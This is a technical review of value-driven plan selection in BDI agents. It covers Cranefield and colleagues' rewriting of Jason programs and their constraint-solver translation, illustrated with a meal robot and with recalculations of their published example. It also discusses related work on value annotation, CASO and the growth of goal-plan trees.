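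A second test, with 250 agents whose priorities were largely random, exposed an error in the model's scores, not in the agents' priorities. In the model's scores, the Conservatives demoted some values but Labour demoted none, so agents without a clear ideology tended to vote Labour. The meal robot would have the same problem if its programmer forgot to enter the drawbacks of pizza.

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whole plans. Its agent, ValuePlanner, runs in a simulated home and has no assigned task. The agent has seven values adapted from Schwartz's ten, each with a fixed weight. One instance of GPT-4.1 proposes a list of sub-goals, such as a clean table or a full cup. Another judges whether a different list would bring a larger gain in value and suggests changes. After up to four rounds, a conventional planning program works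 out the actions.

The total gain is the sum, over all steps and values, of the change in each value multiplied by its weight. This sum does not include targets or shortfalls, so the agent could in principle keep raising its total by repeating one action, such as wiping the same table. To prevent this, the instructions tell the model to give less credit for repeated actions. In the 2017 formula, *f* has a similar effect, because a plan scores lower as its value approaches the target.

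Across ten scenarios, ValuePlanner achieved an average gain of 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best of four other agents. Without the critic it achieved 12.4, so most of the advantage came from revising the plans. In a test of how well an observer could work out the agent's priorities from its behaviour, ValuePlanner scored 0.80, about the same as the simplest of the other agents, which scored 0.81.

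The judge in both tests was another language model, GPT-5, working from the same definitions of the values. The researchers therefore asked 13 people to compare pairs of action sequences, and their judgements correlated strongly with the model's scores. In a second small study, people inferred the agent's priorities from its behaviour better than chance. These results are useful support, but the studies covered few situations, with 20 comparisons in one and 16 action sequences in the other.

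Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* that using one language model to judge another is circular. Both models have similar biases from training, so the judge may approve of a caricature, such as a wildly aggressive reply from a character who is supposed to be irritable. When the team instructed a model to reason more intensively about a person's psychology, the population it simulated became less varied. At the highest reasoning setting, the variance in values was 41% lower than among real people.

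Their alternative is a separate scoring model trained on human behaviour, drawn from 1.1 million reviews, forum posts and location check-ins. When this model was used to choose among candidate actions, the variance came within about 1% of the human figure. This reduces the circularity but does not remove it, since an automatic tool still inferred people's values from text. The scoring model also learns what people do, which may differ from what they value. For example, someone who cares about health may still order a pizza every Friday, and a care robot trained on that record would learn to order it too.

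### Would two people write the same number?

All these methods depend on judgements about which values an action or text involves. Several recent studies have measured how much people agree on these judgements.

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 1,079 people of the values expressed in 5,211 social media posts. Agreement between raters was low. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities thought it expressed concern for others, and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed substantially about humility. The paper treats both readings as valid, so taking a majority vote would discard real differences between people. A standard GPT model agreed with the raters even less than they agreed with one another. A model adapted to each person, using a small number of their own ratings, matched that person's judgements 66% better,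 by rank correlation, than other people's ratings did. A meal robot could do something similar by asking its user to rate a few meals.

People still disagree when the questions are simpler and the texts are clearer. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave two people 1,000 short Russian texts and asked them to label each with its main value, using Schwartz's list of ten. The annotators had definitions and examples. The researchers had also selected texts on which two language models agreed, which probably made the task easier. Even so, the two people chose the same value only 62.4% of the time.

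The same study tested 20 language models, which matched the reference label 68.3% of the time on average. Half of their errors confused neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, about twice the share expected by chance. Some confusions went mostly in one direction. For example, the models labelled universalism as benevolence in 29.5% of cases, but benevolence as universalism in only 2.9%. Averaging several models would not remove an error that most of them share. A meal robot that relied on such labels might regularly treat a plan that is good for the planet as a kindness to its user.

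Annotators agreed much more closely in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) than in the Russian study by Chetvergov and colleagues. In the 2026 paper, two annotators labelled 240 texts written by GPT-4o, marking whether each value was present and what stance the text took on it. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.81, compared with 0.58 in the Russian study. One likely reason is that they could mark several values in the same text, while the Russian study required annotators to choose one.

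Expert checks do not always measure disagreement between experts. For *Labels have Human Values* (2026), ten psychologists judged whether 3,000 value labels assigned by a language model were correct. Each psychologist checked a tenth of the labels for every value, so no single person's bias could distort the results for one value. But only one psychologist saw each label, so the check could not measure how often two experts would differ. The choice of annotators also matters. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) uses 5,270 arguments whose annotators all had a Western background, so agreement among them would not show that people elsewhere read the arguments the same way.

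These studies mostly identify which values are present, while the meal robot also needs the size of each effect. Suppose one annotator estimates that eating a pizza lowers health by 5 points and another estimates 15. If health starts at 95, its importance after the meal is 100 by the first estimate and 400 by the second, a difference of 300. If health starts at 50, its importance is 3,025 or 4,225, a difference of 1,200. Because of the squaring, the same disagreement matters more when the user's health is already poor.

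Researchers can also check the numbers indirectly, by comparing an agent's behaviour with people's. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Agents with values and norms fell within the range of human behaviour more often than the other models tested. This is evidence for the model as a whole, but it cannot confirm the individual numbers, because incorrect weights can still produce the right behaviour, as they did when predicting the Shanghai drivers' routes.

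## How can values guide the agent while its interpreter stays the same?

Cranefield and colleagues use values to choose between plans by rewriting the agent's program before it runs. This adds a context condition to each plan that rules it out if a constraint solver has picked a different plan for the same goal. The interpreter tests context conditions as usual and adopts the one plan, if any, that passes.

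To request this, the programmer writes VBR(G) in a plan body in place of the ordinary sub-goal !G. VBR(G) is modelled on Plan(P), a construct from the work that led to Sardiña and Padgham (2011), *A BDI agent programming language with failure handling, declarative goals, and planning*. Plan(P) makes an agent look ahead for a sequence of steps that will succeed. Cranefield and colleagues assume that several courses of action would succeed, and use the look-ahead to compare their consequences.

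### Rewriting a plan

A preprocessor first collects every plan that could help achieve G. It starts with the plans that G triggers, then adds the plans for their sub-goals, and so on down the goal-plan tree. The plans for each goal have numbers so the solver can refer to them. In the meal robot's program, the goal *serve_meal* has three plans: the frozen dinner (1), the pizza (2) and the toast (3).

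The preprocessor then makes two changes to each plan, both using existing Jason features. One of these features is the annotation, which is extra information in square brackets after a belief or goal. Jason uses annotations to record where a belief came from, such as a sensor or another agent. These general-purpose annotations are unrelated to the value annotations, which specify how much a plan raises or lowers health or wealth.

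Here are the request for a meal and the pizza plan as the programmer writes them:

```
+hungry(user) <- VBR(serve_meal).

+!serve_meal : open(pizzeria)
    <- !fetch(pizza); serve(pizza).
```

And here they are after preprocessing:

```
+hungry(user)
    <- .callSolver(Choice); !serve_meal[choice(Choice)].

+!serve_meal[choice(Choice)]
    : ((not .ground(Choice)) | Choice[serve_meal] = 2)
      & open(pizzeria)
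    <- !fetch(pizza)[choice(Choice)]; serve(pizza).
```

VBR(serve_meal) has become two steps. The first calls the solver, which stores a course of action in the variable *Choice* as one plan number for each goal. The second is the ordinary goal with this course of action attached as an annotation. The pizza plan passes the same annotation to its sub-goal *fetch*, so goals lower in the tree carry it too.

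The new part of the context condition has two halves, joined by a vertical bar that means "or". *Choice[serve_meal] = 2* is shorthand for checking that the solver's entry for *serve_meal* is 2, the number of the pizza plan. The other half uses *.ground*, Jason's built-in test for whether a term still contains a variable without a value. If *Choice* has no value, this half is true for every plan, and only the original context conditions matter. The ampersand means "and", so the pizzeria must be open in either case.

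### Following the program as it runs

Suppose the freezer is stocked, the pizzeria is open and the pavement is dry. The robot has two plans for fetching a pizza. Plan 1 is to drive, which applies only if the pavement is icy. Plan 2 is to walk, which has no context condition.

When the robot comes to believe that its user is hungry, the interpreter adopts the plan for that event and executes its first step. This is the solver call, which Jason treats as an internal action, meaning a piece of Java code that the agent runs as a step in a plan. The solver considers the whole tree and returns pizza for *serve_meal* and walking for *fetch*. The interpreter next posts *serve_meal* with this answer attached, and finds three relevant plans:

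| Plan for *serve_meal* | Original condition | Matches the solver's choice | Applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Frozen dinner | Holds | No | No |
| 2. Pizza | Holds | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Toast | None | No | No |

*selectOption* receives a list containing only the pizza plan and returns it, whereas the default rule in the original program would have returned the frozen dinner plan. The pizza plan then posts *fetch* with the same annotation. The interpreter checks the two *fetch* plans in the same way, and the robot walks.

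The answer contains one entry per goal, which could cause problems in a larger program. If a plan for a two-course meal posted the goal *cook* twice, the same entry would apply to both courses. The preprocessor would have to name the two occurrences differently before the solver could choose a different method for each.

### What stays unchanged

The interpreter does not change. The method needs annotations, the *.ground* test and user-written internal actions, all of which Jason provides. It can keep the default *selectOption* because there is only one plan in the list to choose from.

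Jason still runs the same language, but the programmer has to write VBR(G) and the value annotations. Other extensions of Jason have also used rewriting. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, rewrite plans to add kinds of goal that AgentSpeak lacks. For example, they end a robot's plan for driving somewhere with a test of whether the robot believes it has arrived. If it does not, the plan fails, even though the robot carried out every earlier step. They argue that such rewriting removes the need to extend the language or its formal semantics.

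The value state is the only addition to the agent that could count as a new mental attitude. The rewritten plans don't update it, so after the user has eaten the pizza, another part of the system has to lower the number for health.

### Plans the method cannot handle

The preprocessor processes the program once, before the agent starts, so Cranefield and colleagues rule out changes to the plans at run time. Some agents need such changes. Bordini and Hübner, in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, mention a mechanism that lets an agent with no plan for an event ask other agents for one. If the meal robot obtained a plan for soup this way, the solver would not have evaluated it, but the interpreter could still select it. In Jason, a plan whose trigger has no annotation is relevant to a goal with any annotations, and the soup plan would lack the extra context condition. It would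 therefore be applicable alongside the solver's choice, and the default rule would pick it whenever it came first in the list.

The plan tree also cannot contain cycles, because the solver needs a finite set of choices. A robot that reminds its user to drink every hour could not put the hourly loop inside a VBR goal, but it could use VBR for each reminder.

The third restriction concerns query goals, which request information the agent does not have when the solver runs. In the full version of the meal robot, the plan for getting to the pizzeria begins by checking the weather, and the robot can walk only if the weather is good. Cranefield and colleagues assume that the programmer can give a probability for each answer, here 50% each for good and bad weather. The solver first uses these probabilities to calculate an average. Walking adds 4 points to health and driving adds none, so it counts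 the trip as 2 points. Once the robot has checked the weather, it calls the solver again to choose how to travel. This works only if the query is the first step of its plan, so the method could not handle a plan that collected the ingredients and then asked the user how hungry they were.

### The case for choosing late

A BDI agent normally waits until it reaches a goal to choose a plan for it, so that it can use its latest beliefs. The solver makes all the choices at the start, when some goals may be an hour away. In *Preference-based reasoning in BDI agent systems*, Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015) describe an agent that scores the available plans by the user's preferences each time it reaches a goal. They rejected the alternative of computing possible executions in advance and comparing them.

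One of their two reasons is that the number of possible executions grows quickly with the size of the tree. Much of this growth comes from plan failure, because an agent whose plan fails may try the alternatives in many different orders. The growth matters less for Cranefield and colleagues, whose solver assigns exactly one plan to each goal on the assumption that the plan will work.

The other, more serious reason is that an agent cannot know in advance which plans will be available later, and BDI agents are designed in large part to adapt to circumstances. Visser and colleagues stress that their preferences never remove an option, so if the preferred plan is unavailable, the agent takes another. The extra context condition in a rewritten plan does remove options, and in the trace above it made two good meals inapplicable.

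But choosing late also has a drawback, as Visser and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a travel agent program books the most expensive accommodation because the user prefers it, then has too little money left to satisfy the user's preferences about transport and luggage. A solver that considers the whole trip can avoid this, but it is unclear how much of its ability to react the agent has to give up.

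The agent keeps some of its ability to react to changes. The solver fixes only the choices under the VBR goal, so the robot can still answer the door or respond to a fire alarm on the way to serving dinner. The rewritten plans also keep their original context conditions, which the interpreter still tests just before it adopts a plan. If the pizzeria closes after the solver has run, the robot will not set out for it.

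### When the chosen plan fails

The outcome depends on how the programmer has prepared for failure. When the pizzeria is closed, the pizza plan's original condition is false and the other two plans do not match the solver's choice, so no plan is applicable. Jason treats this as a failure, even though the agent could eat the dinner in the freezer. In the original program, the agent would have had a different meal.

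Bordini and Hübner write the failure event for a goal G as -!G. If the programmer has not written a recovery plan for this event, the failure passes to the goal that needed G. Jason abandons the whole intention if it finds no recovery plan at any level. A robot without recovery plans would leave its user hungry, so the rewriting makes these plans more important.

Cranefield and colleagues say that the recovery plan should post the goal again without the solver's choices. Otherwise the agent would be bound to the plan that has just failed. In Jason this takes some care. A plan whose trigger has an annotation is not relevant to a goal without one, so a bare *!serve_meal* would match none of the rewritten plans. Nor would it help to keep the original plans in the file as well. They have no annotation in their triggers, so they would also be relevant to the goal that carries the solver's answer,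 and would offer the robot the very options that the solver had rejected. The simplest solution is to keep the annotation but leave its variable empty:

```
-!serve_meal <- !serve_meal[choice(_)].
```

The underscore stands for a variable with no value. Every plan now passes the *.ground* test, and the robot chooses among the meals that are possible at that moment. For BDI languages without annotations, Cranefield and colleagues suggest adding a copy of each plan with an extra argument to hold the choice. This avoids the problem because the original plans still handle the plain goal.

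The recovery restores the agent's flexibility by no longer using values to choose plans. With the variable empty, the default rule applies again, and the robot serves the frozen dinner because that plan comes first in the file. The empty variable also passes down to the sub-goals, so the robot chooses their plans by file order too.

A programmer who wants values to guide the second attempt could write VBR(serve_meal) in the recovery plan, which would call the solver again. This works for the closed pizzeria because the robot's beliefs have changed and the solver can take that into account. If the robot arrives at an open pizzeria and finds that it has sold out, the program must record this as a belief and the pizza plan must test for it. Otherwise, the solver is likely to return the same answer, and the robot could keep going back to the same pizzeria.

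The second attempt also starts from a different state of the world. Hübner and colleagues point out that an agent's actions change the world, so the interpreter cannot undo them when a plan fails. If the robot paid for a pizza and then dropped it, the money is gone. The solver will overestimate the user's wealth in the second attempt unless the value state includes the cost of the first.

### When beliefs change and nothing fails

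Recovery begins only after a failure. Hübner and colleagues list three causes of failure: the agent has no applicable plan, a test of its beliefs fails, or an action fails. Many changes that should affect a decision cause none of these.

Suppose the pavement freezes after the solver has chosen walking but before the robot reaches the goal *fetch*. In the original program, the driving plan would apply, and the robot would take the car because that plan comes first. In the rewritten program, only the walking plan matches the solver's choice, and it has no context condition that could fail, so the robot walks on the ice.

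The programmer can prevent this by adding "the pavement is not icy" to the conditions for walking, so that the change counts as a failure. The original program didn't need that condition, because the driving plan took precedence. Programmers who use VBR have to state when each plan becomes a bad idea, because they can no longer rely on a better plan to displace it.

They can also cause a failure deliberately. According to Jason's *Class fail_goal*, this internal action aborts a goal as though its plan had failed, which triggers the recovery plan. The following plan would respond to ice at any point in the task:

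```
+icy(pavement) <- .fail_goal(serve_meal).
```

Combined with a recovery plan that calls the solver again, this gives the agent a new course of action based on its new beliefs, without any change to the interpreter. Both this method and the second solver call after a query work well for changes the programmer foresaw. But the first requires the programmer to write a recovery plan for every belief that might matter, and the second responds only to the questions the programmer put in the plan.

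Changes in the values themselves are harder to detect. If the user's doctor phones with a bad blood test while the robot is on its way to the pizzeria, health becomes much more urgent, but no context condition refers to the value state, so the robot still brings back the pizza. This may be acceptable for a half-hour task, but it would be a serious fault in a health coach that fixed a course of action for the next three months.

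One remedy is to use VBR for smaller goals, so that the solver runs more often and outdated answers are replaced sooner. Winikoff and colleagues go further in their work on norms, adding a context condition that compares the plans again at every choice. With smaller goals, however, the solver considers less of the tree. For example, eating a pizza lowers the user's health by 5 points, and walking to fetch it raises it by 4. A solver that considers the meal and the trip together counts a loss of 1 point if the weather is good, while one that considers only the meal counts a loss of 5 and may therefore reject the pizza.

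## How does a constraint solver pick the best course of action?

To weigh a pizza and the walk to fetch it together, a constraint solver needs the whole goal-plan tree expressed as variables, conditions and an objective. Cranefield and colleagues give rules for translating the tree automatically and test them on one example, which involves a single meal.

### The meal and its effects

The meal robot considers only desire, health, wealth and sustainability, but a real one would also have to consider factors such as dietary prescriptions and delivery speed. The local pizza company is within walking distance. The multinational one, which Cranefield and colleagues call "evil", is cheaper but less sustainable.

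These are the value annotations at each stage of the meal. The last column adds them up in the order desire, health, wealth, sustainability.

| Meal | Choosing it | Fetching or making it | Eating it | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza, on foot | Desire +20 | Health +4, wealth −20, sustainability +10 | Health −5 | (20, −1, −20, 10) |
| Local pizza, by car | Desire +20 | Wealth −20, sustainability +7 | Health −5 | (20, −5, −20, 7) |
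| "Evil" pizza | Desire +20 | Wealth −10, sustainability −5 | Health −5 | (20, −5, −10, −5) |
| Frozen meal | Desire +10 | Wealth −7, sustainability +15 | Health +10 | (10, 10, −7, 15) |
| Toast | Desire +5 | Wealth −1, sustainability +20 | Health −10 | (5, −10, −1, 20) |

### Why the agent cannot decide one goal at a time

The first stage, the choice of dish, affects only desire. Suppose every target is 100 and the current levels are 80 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. An agent that compares the dishes by the annotations on this choice will pick pizza, because its 20 points raise desire to its target. Later stages affect the other three values, when the robot can no longer change the dish. If all saliences are 1, the combined importance of the four values after the meal is about 9,521 with local pizza and 6,654 with the frozen meal. Lower is better, so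 pizza is the worse choice.

Cranefield and colleagues use constraints because different parts of the tree depend on each other. If the agent worked upwards from the bottom of the tree, choosing the best plan in each branch separately, those plans might not fit together. For example, the most desired dish is pizza, the cheapest thing to prepare is toast and the healthiest thing to eat is the frozen meal, but no single meal combines all three.

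Squaring the shortfalls creates a second kind of dependency, even between branches that any plan can follow, because the best plan for one sub-goal can depend on the plan chosen for another. Suppose health is 11 points short of its target and wealth is 10 points short. The agent has two sub-goals, and each has one plan that adds 10 to health and another that adds 10 to wealth. If the agent judges each sub-goal separately, it picks the health plan both times, because health is further below its target. Two health plans leave health above its target and wealth still 10 short, for a total squared shortfall of 10² = 100. One plan of each kind leaves health 1 short and wealth on target, for a total of 1² = 1.

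### Turning the tree into constraints

The translation gives each node in the tree a variable for its effect, a list of four numbers, one for each value. If a node has a value annotation, its effect equals that annotation, and the translation ignores everything below that node. Otherwise, the effect of a plan is the sum of the effects of its sub-goals, since the agent has to achieve all of them.

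A goal needs only one of its plans, so it also gets a switch for each plan, set to 0 or 1, and exactly one switch must be 1. If a plan's switch is 1, the goal's effect equals the plan's effect, the plan's context condition holds, and any variable the plan sets has the corresponding value (this is called a binding).

Here is the part of the tree where the robot chooses a dish, adapted from Cranefield and colleagues' example:

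```
choose[1] + choose[2] + choose[3] = 1

choose[1] = 1  ⇒  effect(choose) = effect(pizza), food = 1
choose[2] = 1  ⇒  effect(choose) = (10, 0, 0, 0), food = 2, provider = 3
choose[3] = 1  ⇒  effect(choose) = (5, 0, 0, 0),  food = 3, provider = 3

effect(pizza) = effect(choose_provider)

choose_provider[1] = 1  ⇒  effect(choose_provider) = (20, 0, 0, 0), provider = 1
choose_provider[2] = 1  ⇒  effect(choose_provider) = (20, 0, 0, 0), provider = 2
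```

The arrow means "implies". For *food*, 1 means pizza, 2 the frozen meal and 3 toast. For *provider*, 1 means the multinational, 2 the local company and 3 the user's own kitchen.

The bindings connect this part of the tree to the rest. The plan for fetching a pizza has the context condition *food* = 1, so its switch cannot be on if the robot has chosen toast. The solver can also reason from plans back to bindings. If the toaster is broken and the plan for making toast tests for that, the solver will not choose toast. An ordinary BDI interpreter would choose the dish first and detect the broken toaster only when it reached the goal of preparing the dish.

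The published example also requires exactly one *choose_provider* switch to be on, whichever dish the robot chooses. Taken literally, this rules out the frozen meal and the toast, because one of the two pizza companies would always be the provider, while both home-made meals require *provider* = 3. A programmer can avoid the contradiction by making the provider switches add up to *choose[1]* instead of 1, so that the robot picks a pizza company only when it has chosen pizza. The same correction applies to any goal that arises under only some of the available plans.

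Since the robot doesn't yet know the weather, the translation makes one copy of the trip to the local pizzeria for good weather and one for bad. In the bad-weather copy, the robot has to drive. In the good-weather copy it can do either, and walking is better for both health and sustainability. The effect of the trip is the average of the two copies, weighted by their probabilities:

```
0.5 × (0, 4, −20, 10)  +  0.5 × (0, 0, −20, 7)  =  (0, 2, −20, 8.5)
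```

With the annotations for choosing and eating the pizza, the total for local pizza is (20, −3, −20, 8.5).

Many numerical solvers accept equations and inequalities but not "if… then" conditions. Cranefield and colleagues therefore use YALMIP, a modelling library for MATLAB, which converts these conditions into inequalities. According to YALMIP's *Logics and integer-programming representations*, the condition "if *a* then *f(x)* ≤ 0" becomes *f(x)* ≤ *M*(1 − *a*), where *a* is either 0 or 1 and *M* is a large number. When *a* is 1, *f(x)* must be at most 0, and when *a* is 0, the limit is *M*, which is too large to restrict *f(x)*.

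For example, "if *choose[1]* is on, then *food* = 1" becomes two inequalities:

```
food − 1 ≤ 2 × (1 − choose[1])
1 − food ≤ 2 × (1 − choose[1])
```

If the switch is on, *food* must be 1; otherwise it can be anything from 1 to 3. Here *M* = 2 is large enough because *food* never exceeds 3. YALMIP's *Big-M and convex hulls* stresses that the user should give every variable explicit limits, since the conversion needs them. The programmer of a meal robot would therefore have to state how far each value can rise or fall during a meal.

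### What the solver minimises

The objective adds up the current importance of all the values:

```
minimise   Σ  sal(v,g) × (max(T(v) − S(v), 0))²
           v
```

As before, T(v) is the target for value *v*, S(v) is its level, and sal(v,g) is its salience for goal *g*. S(v) must be the level after the meal, which is the present level plus the total change, because otherwise the solver would have nothing to compare.

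The formula does not specify which goal *g* refers to. The tree contains many goals, but the objective has only one salience for each value. The simplest reading is that *g* is the goal the programmer wrote inside VBR(G), here the goal of feeding the user. Health then has the same weight in the choice of transport as in the choice of dish. Yet Cranefield and colleagues also mention the salience of wealth for preparing a meal, which is a sub-goal. A programmer would have to change the formula to use different weights at different points in the tree.

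The implementation uses MOSEK, a commercial optimiser. Solvers for this kind of problem usually start by letting the switches take fractional values, as if the robot could serve half a pizza and half a slice of toast. The best total with fractions allowed is a limit that no real meal can beat. The solver then tries one switch at 0 and at 1, and works out a new limit for each case. It can drop a case as soon as its limit is worse than the total for a complete meal already found, so it often avoids checking every combination.

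The meal problem has 194 variables and 370 constraints. MOSEK solved it in an average of 0.2324 seconds over 10 runs on a 2.6 GHz laptop-class processor. The preprocessor generates the constraints once, since they depend only on the program. Before each meal, the agent supplies only the current levels, saliences and beliefs.

### The four reported meals

Cranefield and colleagues describe the solver's choice in four situations:

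| Situation | Reported choice |
|---|---|
| Equal saliences, targets of 100, levels of 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability | Local pizza |
| All four values equally important | Frozen meal |
| Wealth somewhat more important than the others, sustainability not important at all | "Evil" pizza |
| Wealth more important than everything else | Toast |

Only the first situation comes with exact levels. The paper does not print the totals that the solver compared, but a reader can calculate them from the published effects. With each salience set to 1, the calculation is:

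| Meal | Levels after the meal | Sum of squared shortfalls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | (120, 60, 73, 35) | 0 + 1,600 + 729 + 4,225 | 6,554 |
| Toast | (115, 40, 79, 40) | 0 + 3,600 + 441 + 3,600 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | (130, 47, 60, 28.5) | 0 + 2,809 + 1,600 + 5,112.25 | 9,521.25 |
| "Evil" pizza | (130, 45, 70, 15) | 0 + 3,025 + 900 + 7,225 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal has the lowest total by a wide margin, and local pizza comes third. The published effects are therefore inconsistent with the published result. Before the meal, the total is 2,500 + 400 + 6,400 = 9,300, so by this measure local pizza leaves the user slightly worse off than no meal.

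The frozen meal ranks above local pizza with any positive saliences because it leaves health, wealth and sustainability at higher levels. Pizza is better only for desire, which is already above its target and so does not affect the ranking. The frozen meal would also rank higher if the formula used plain shortfalls instead of squares. The paper does not give enough detail to say where the disagreement comes from.

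Local pizza can be the best choice in other circumstances. When the levels are 40 for desire, 100 for health, 130 for wealth and 100 for sustainability, it has the lowest total, 1,609. The "evil" pizza follows with 1,650, the frozen meal with 2,500 and toast with 3,125. The result makes sense because this user has money to spare and has gone without favourite foods for a while.

The second reported choice is consistent with the published effects. If all four levels are 50, for example, the frozen meal has a total of 7,674 and the next best, toast, has 9,126. The fourth choice is also consistent, because toast costs less than anything else.

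The third is less straightforward. Cranefield and colleagues explain the choice of the "evil" pizza by its lower cost. It is cheaper than the local pizza, but the frozen meal is cheaper still, subtracting 7 points from wealth instead of 10. When sustainability does not count and desire and health have equal shortfalls and equal saliences, the frozen meal always beats the "evil" pizza. The pizza can win only if desire matters more than health. Suppose desire is 50, health is 90, wealth is 40 and sustainability has a salience of zero. The "evil" pizza then narrowly wins with the lowest total, 6,025, compared with 6,089 for the frozen meal and 6,146 for toast. The reported choice is therefore possible, but it depends on the user's health being good as well as on the price.

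The error in this worked example does not undermine the method of translating a tree into constraints, but the example is the paper's only test of that method. It has four possible meals, so a programmer can check every answer by hand. A similar mismatch between the annotations and the solver's choices would be much harder to notice in a health coach with thousands of courses of action.

### Averaging before squaring ignores risk

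The solver averages the effects of good and bad weather before squaring the shortfalls, and this order affects the result. In the first situation above, local pizza gives a total of 9,101 if the robot walks and 9,954 if it drives. Averaging these two totals gives 9,527.5, while averaging the effects first gives 9,521.25.

The difference is tiny because walking and driving have similar effects. Suppose instead that health is at 50 and a street stall sells a dish that is equally likely to raise it by 30 points or, through food poisoning, lower it by 30. The average effect is zero, so the solver computes an importance of 50² = 2,500 for health, the same as for a safe dish with no effect. But the user will end up at either 80 or 20, with an importance of 400 or 6,400, which averages 3,400. If the possible gain were 32 instead of 30, the solver would prefer the stall's dish to the safe one.

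Averaging before squaring hides a large shortfall whenever an equally large gain is possible. This defeats part of the purpose of squaring, which is to make the agent avoid large shortfalls. The objective could instead compute a separate total for each outcome and average the totals. One question about the weather would require only two sets of totals. However, a plan library with many uncertain questions would need a set for each combination of answers, and the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no question.

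### Earlier BDI agents with solvers

Other researchers had already connected BDI agents to external optimisers. In AgentSpeak(XL) (2002), Bordini and others used a task scheduler to decide which intention to advance next. *CASO* (Dasgupta and Ghose, 2006) addressed the choice of plan. It adds constraints and an objective to AgentSpeak(L), so that an agent can, for example, try to minimise costs while pursuing its goals.

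Dasgupta and Ghose describe the implementation of CASO in *Implementing reactive BDI agents with user-given constraints and objectives*. A CASO plan can include numerical conditions in its context, alongside the usual tests on beliefs. When several plans are applicable, the interpreter passes each plan's conditions to ECLiPSe, an open-source solver. The solver finds the best result each plan allows, and the agent adopts the plan whose result is best. A user can replace the objective while the agent is running, for instance to save time instead of money.

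In the example, a wood fuel supplier must choose between transporting whole sticks to a power station and cutting the wood into chips on the farm first. Each option requires four items, chosen from trucks, machines and workers with different prices. For the sticks, the solver picks one truck at $50, two loading robots at $60 each and one worker at $75, for a total of $245. For the chips, the published solution costs $185 but includes only three items, one fewer than the constraints require. With a fourth item, the lowest possible cost is $235, so chipping on the farm is still the cheaper plan.

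The solver in this example chooses quantities as well as a plan, and the agent passes the quantities to the actions that follow. The values in Cranefield and colleagues' objective could replace the costs in CASO's. But CASO requires changes to Jason's interpreter, which calls the solver when it chooses plans, whereas Cranefield and colleagues call the solver from an ordinary plan step.

CASO also looks ahead differently. The programmer sets how many levels of the goal-plan tree to examine, with zero meaning no look-ahead. The algorithm is based on programs for two-player games and assumes that the environment will change in the worst possible way. It gives each plan the worst result in the branches below it, then picks the plan whose worst result is best. A CASO agent would avoid the street stall because food poisoning is a possible outcome.

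The algorithm is too cautious because it assumes the worst even about choices that the agent itself will make later. For the meal robot, it would judge pizza by the worse of the two companies, even though the robot can order from the better one. Cranefield and colleagues' solver instead optimises over the robot's own choices and averages only over the answers to questions such as what the weather is like.

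Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, in *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*, use constraints earlier, when the agent decides which goals to pursue. A COP is a constraint optimisation problem, and a soft constraint is one that a solution may violate for a penalty. In each cycle, the agent can adopt or reject a new goal, or suspend, modify or drop one it already has. The constraints specify which of these changes are allowed, and the objective combines factors such as each goal's importance and the user's advice.

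In one example, a digital assistant is arranging for its user to attend a conference and buy a laptop when the user asks to attend a second conference. There isn't enough money for everything, and the user has told the assistant not to drop any intention. The best solution is to attend only the main part of the first conference and apply for a travel grant. Once the grant comes through, the assistant can adopt the goal of attending the second conference.

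This model could complement value-based plan selection. A care robot might use it to decide whether to cook dinner or remind its user to take medicine first, and then use Cranefield and colleagues' method to choose the dinner. Thangarajah and colleagues leave the method of solving their problem to later work and have no implementation, so they cannot say whether solving it in every cycle would be practical. They suggest that the agent first estimate whether the benefit of deliberating would justify the computation. Similarly, a meal robot could skip the solver when the freezer is empty and it can only make toast.

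### How the problem grows

The time of 0.2324 seconds is short enough for choosing a meal, but it comes from a single small tree. Cranefield and colleagues leave larger programs to future work. The size of the translated problem should not be the main obstacle, since each node adds only a few variables and constraints, unless it is a question whose answer the agent does not yet know. The translation copies everything below such a question for each possible answer, so the copies multiply when one such question lies below another.

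The number of courses of action grows much faster than the number of nodes. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, derive a formula for a regular tree in which every goal has *j* applicable plans, every plan above the lowest level has *k* sub-goals, and there are *d* levels of goals. If no action fails, the number of ways to achieve the top goal is:

```
j^(1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1))
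```

The exponent is the number of goals that the agent meets along the way, and each of them multiplies the possibilities by *j*. With two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan and three levels, the agent meets 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 goals, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. Slightly larger trees have far more:

| Plans per goal | Sub-goals per plan | Levels | Goals in the tree | Successful executions without failures |
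|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 128 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 91 | 1,594,323 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 157 | 10,460,353,203 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 259 | 1,099,511,627,776 |

Real programs are less regular. Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a workflow system at the carmaker Daimler, whose tree has 57 goals and allows 294,912 successful executions without failures. This count is conservative because they assumed that the plans at the bottom of the tree were simple sequences of actions. The system's developers had trouble finding context conditions that worked in all their test scenarios, although there were only ten.

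The number of successful executions is much higher when an agent can try another plan after a failure, rising from 128 to about 6.3 trillion for the smallest tree in the table. The solver avoids this by assuming that no plan fails, so it does not consider which plans are easiest to recover from. A robot that ignores recovery might choose a cheap restaurant with no alternative nearby over a slightly more expensive one next to three others.

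For value-based selection, the counts without failures are upper limits because they include every combination of the agent's choices, and bindings rule out many of these. In the meal tree, for example, bindings rule out eight of the twelve ways to pair a dish with a preparation. However, having fewer valid combinations does not necessarily make the problem easier, because the solver still has to find them.

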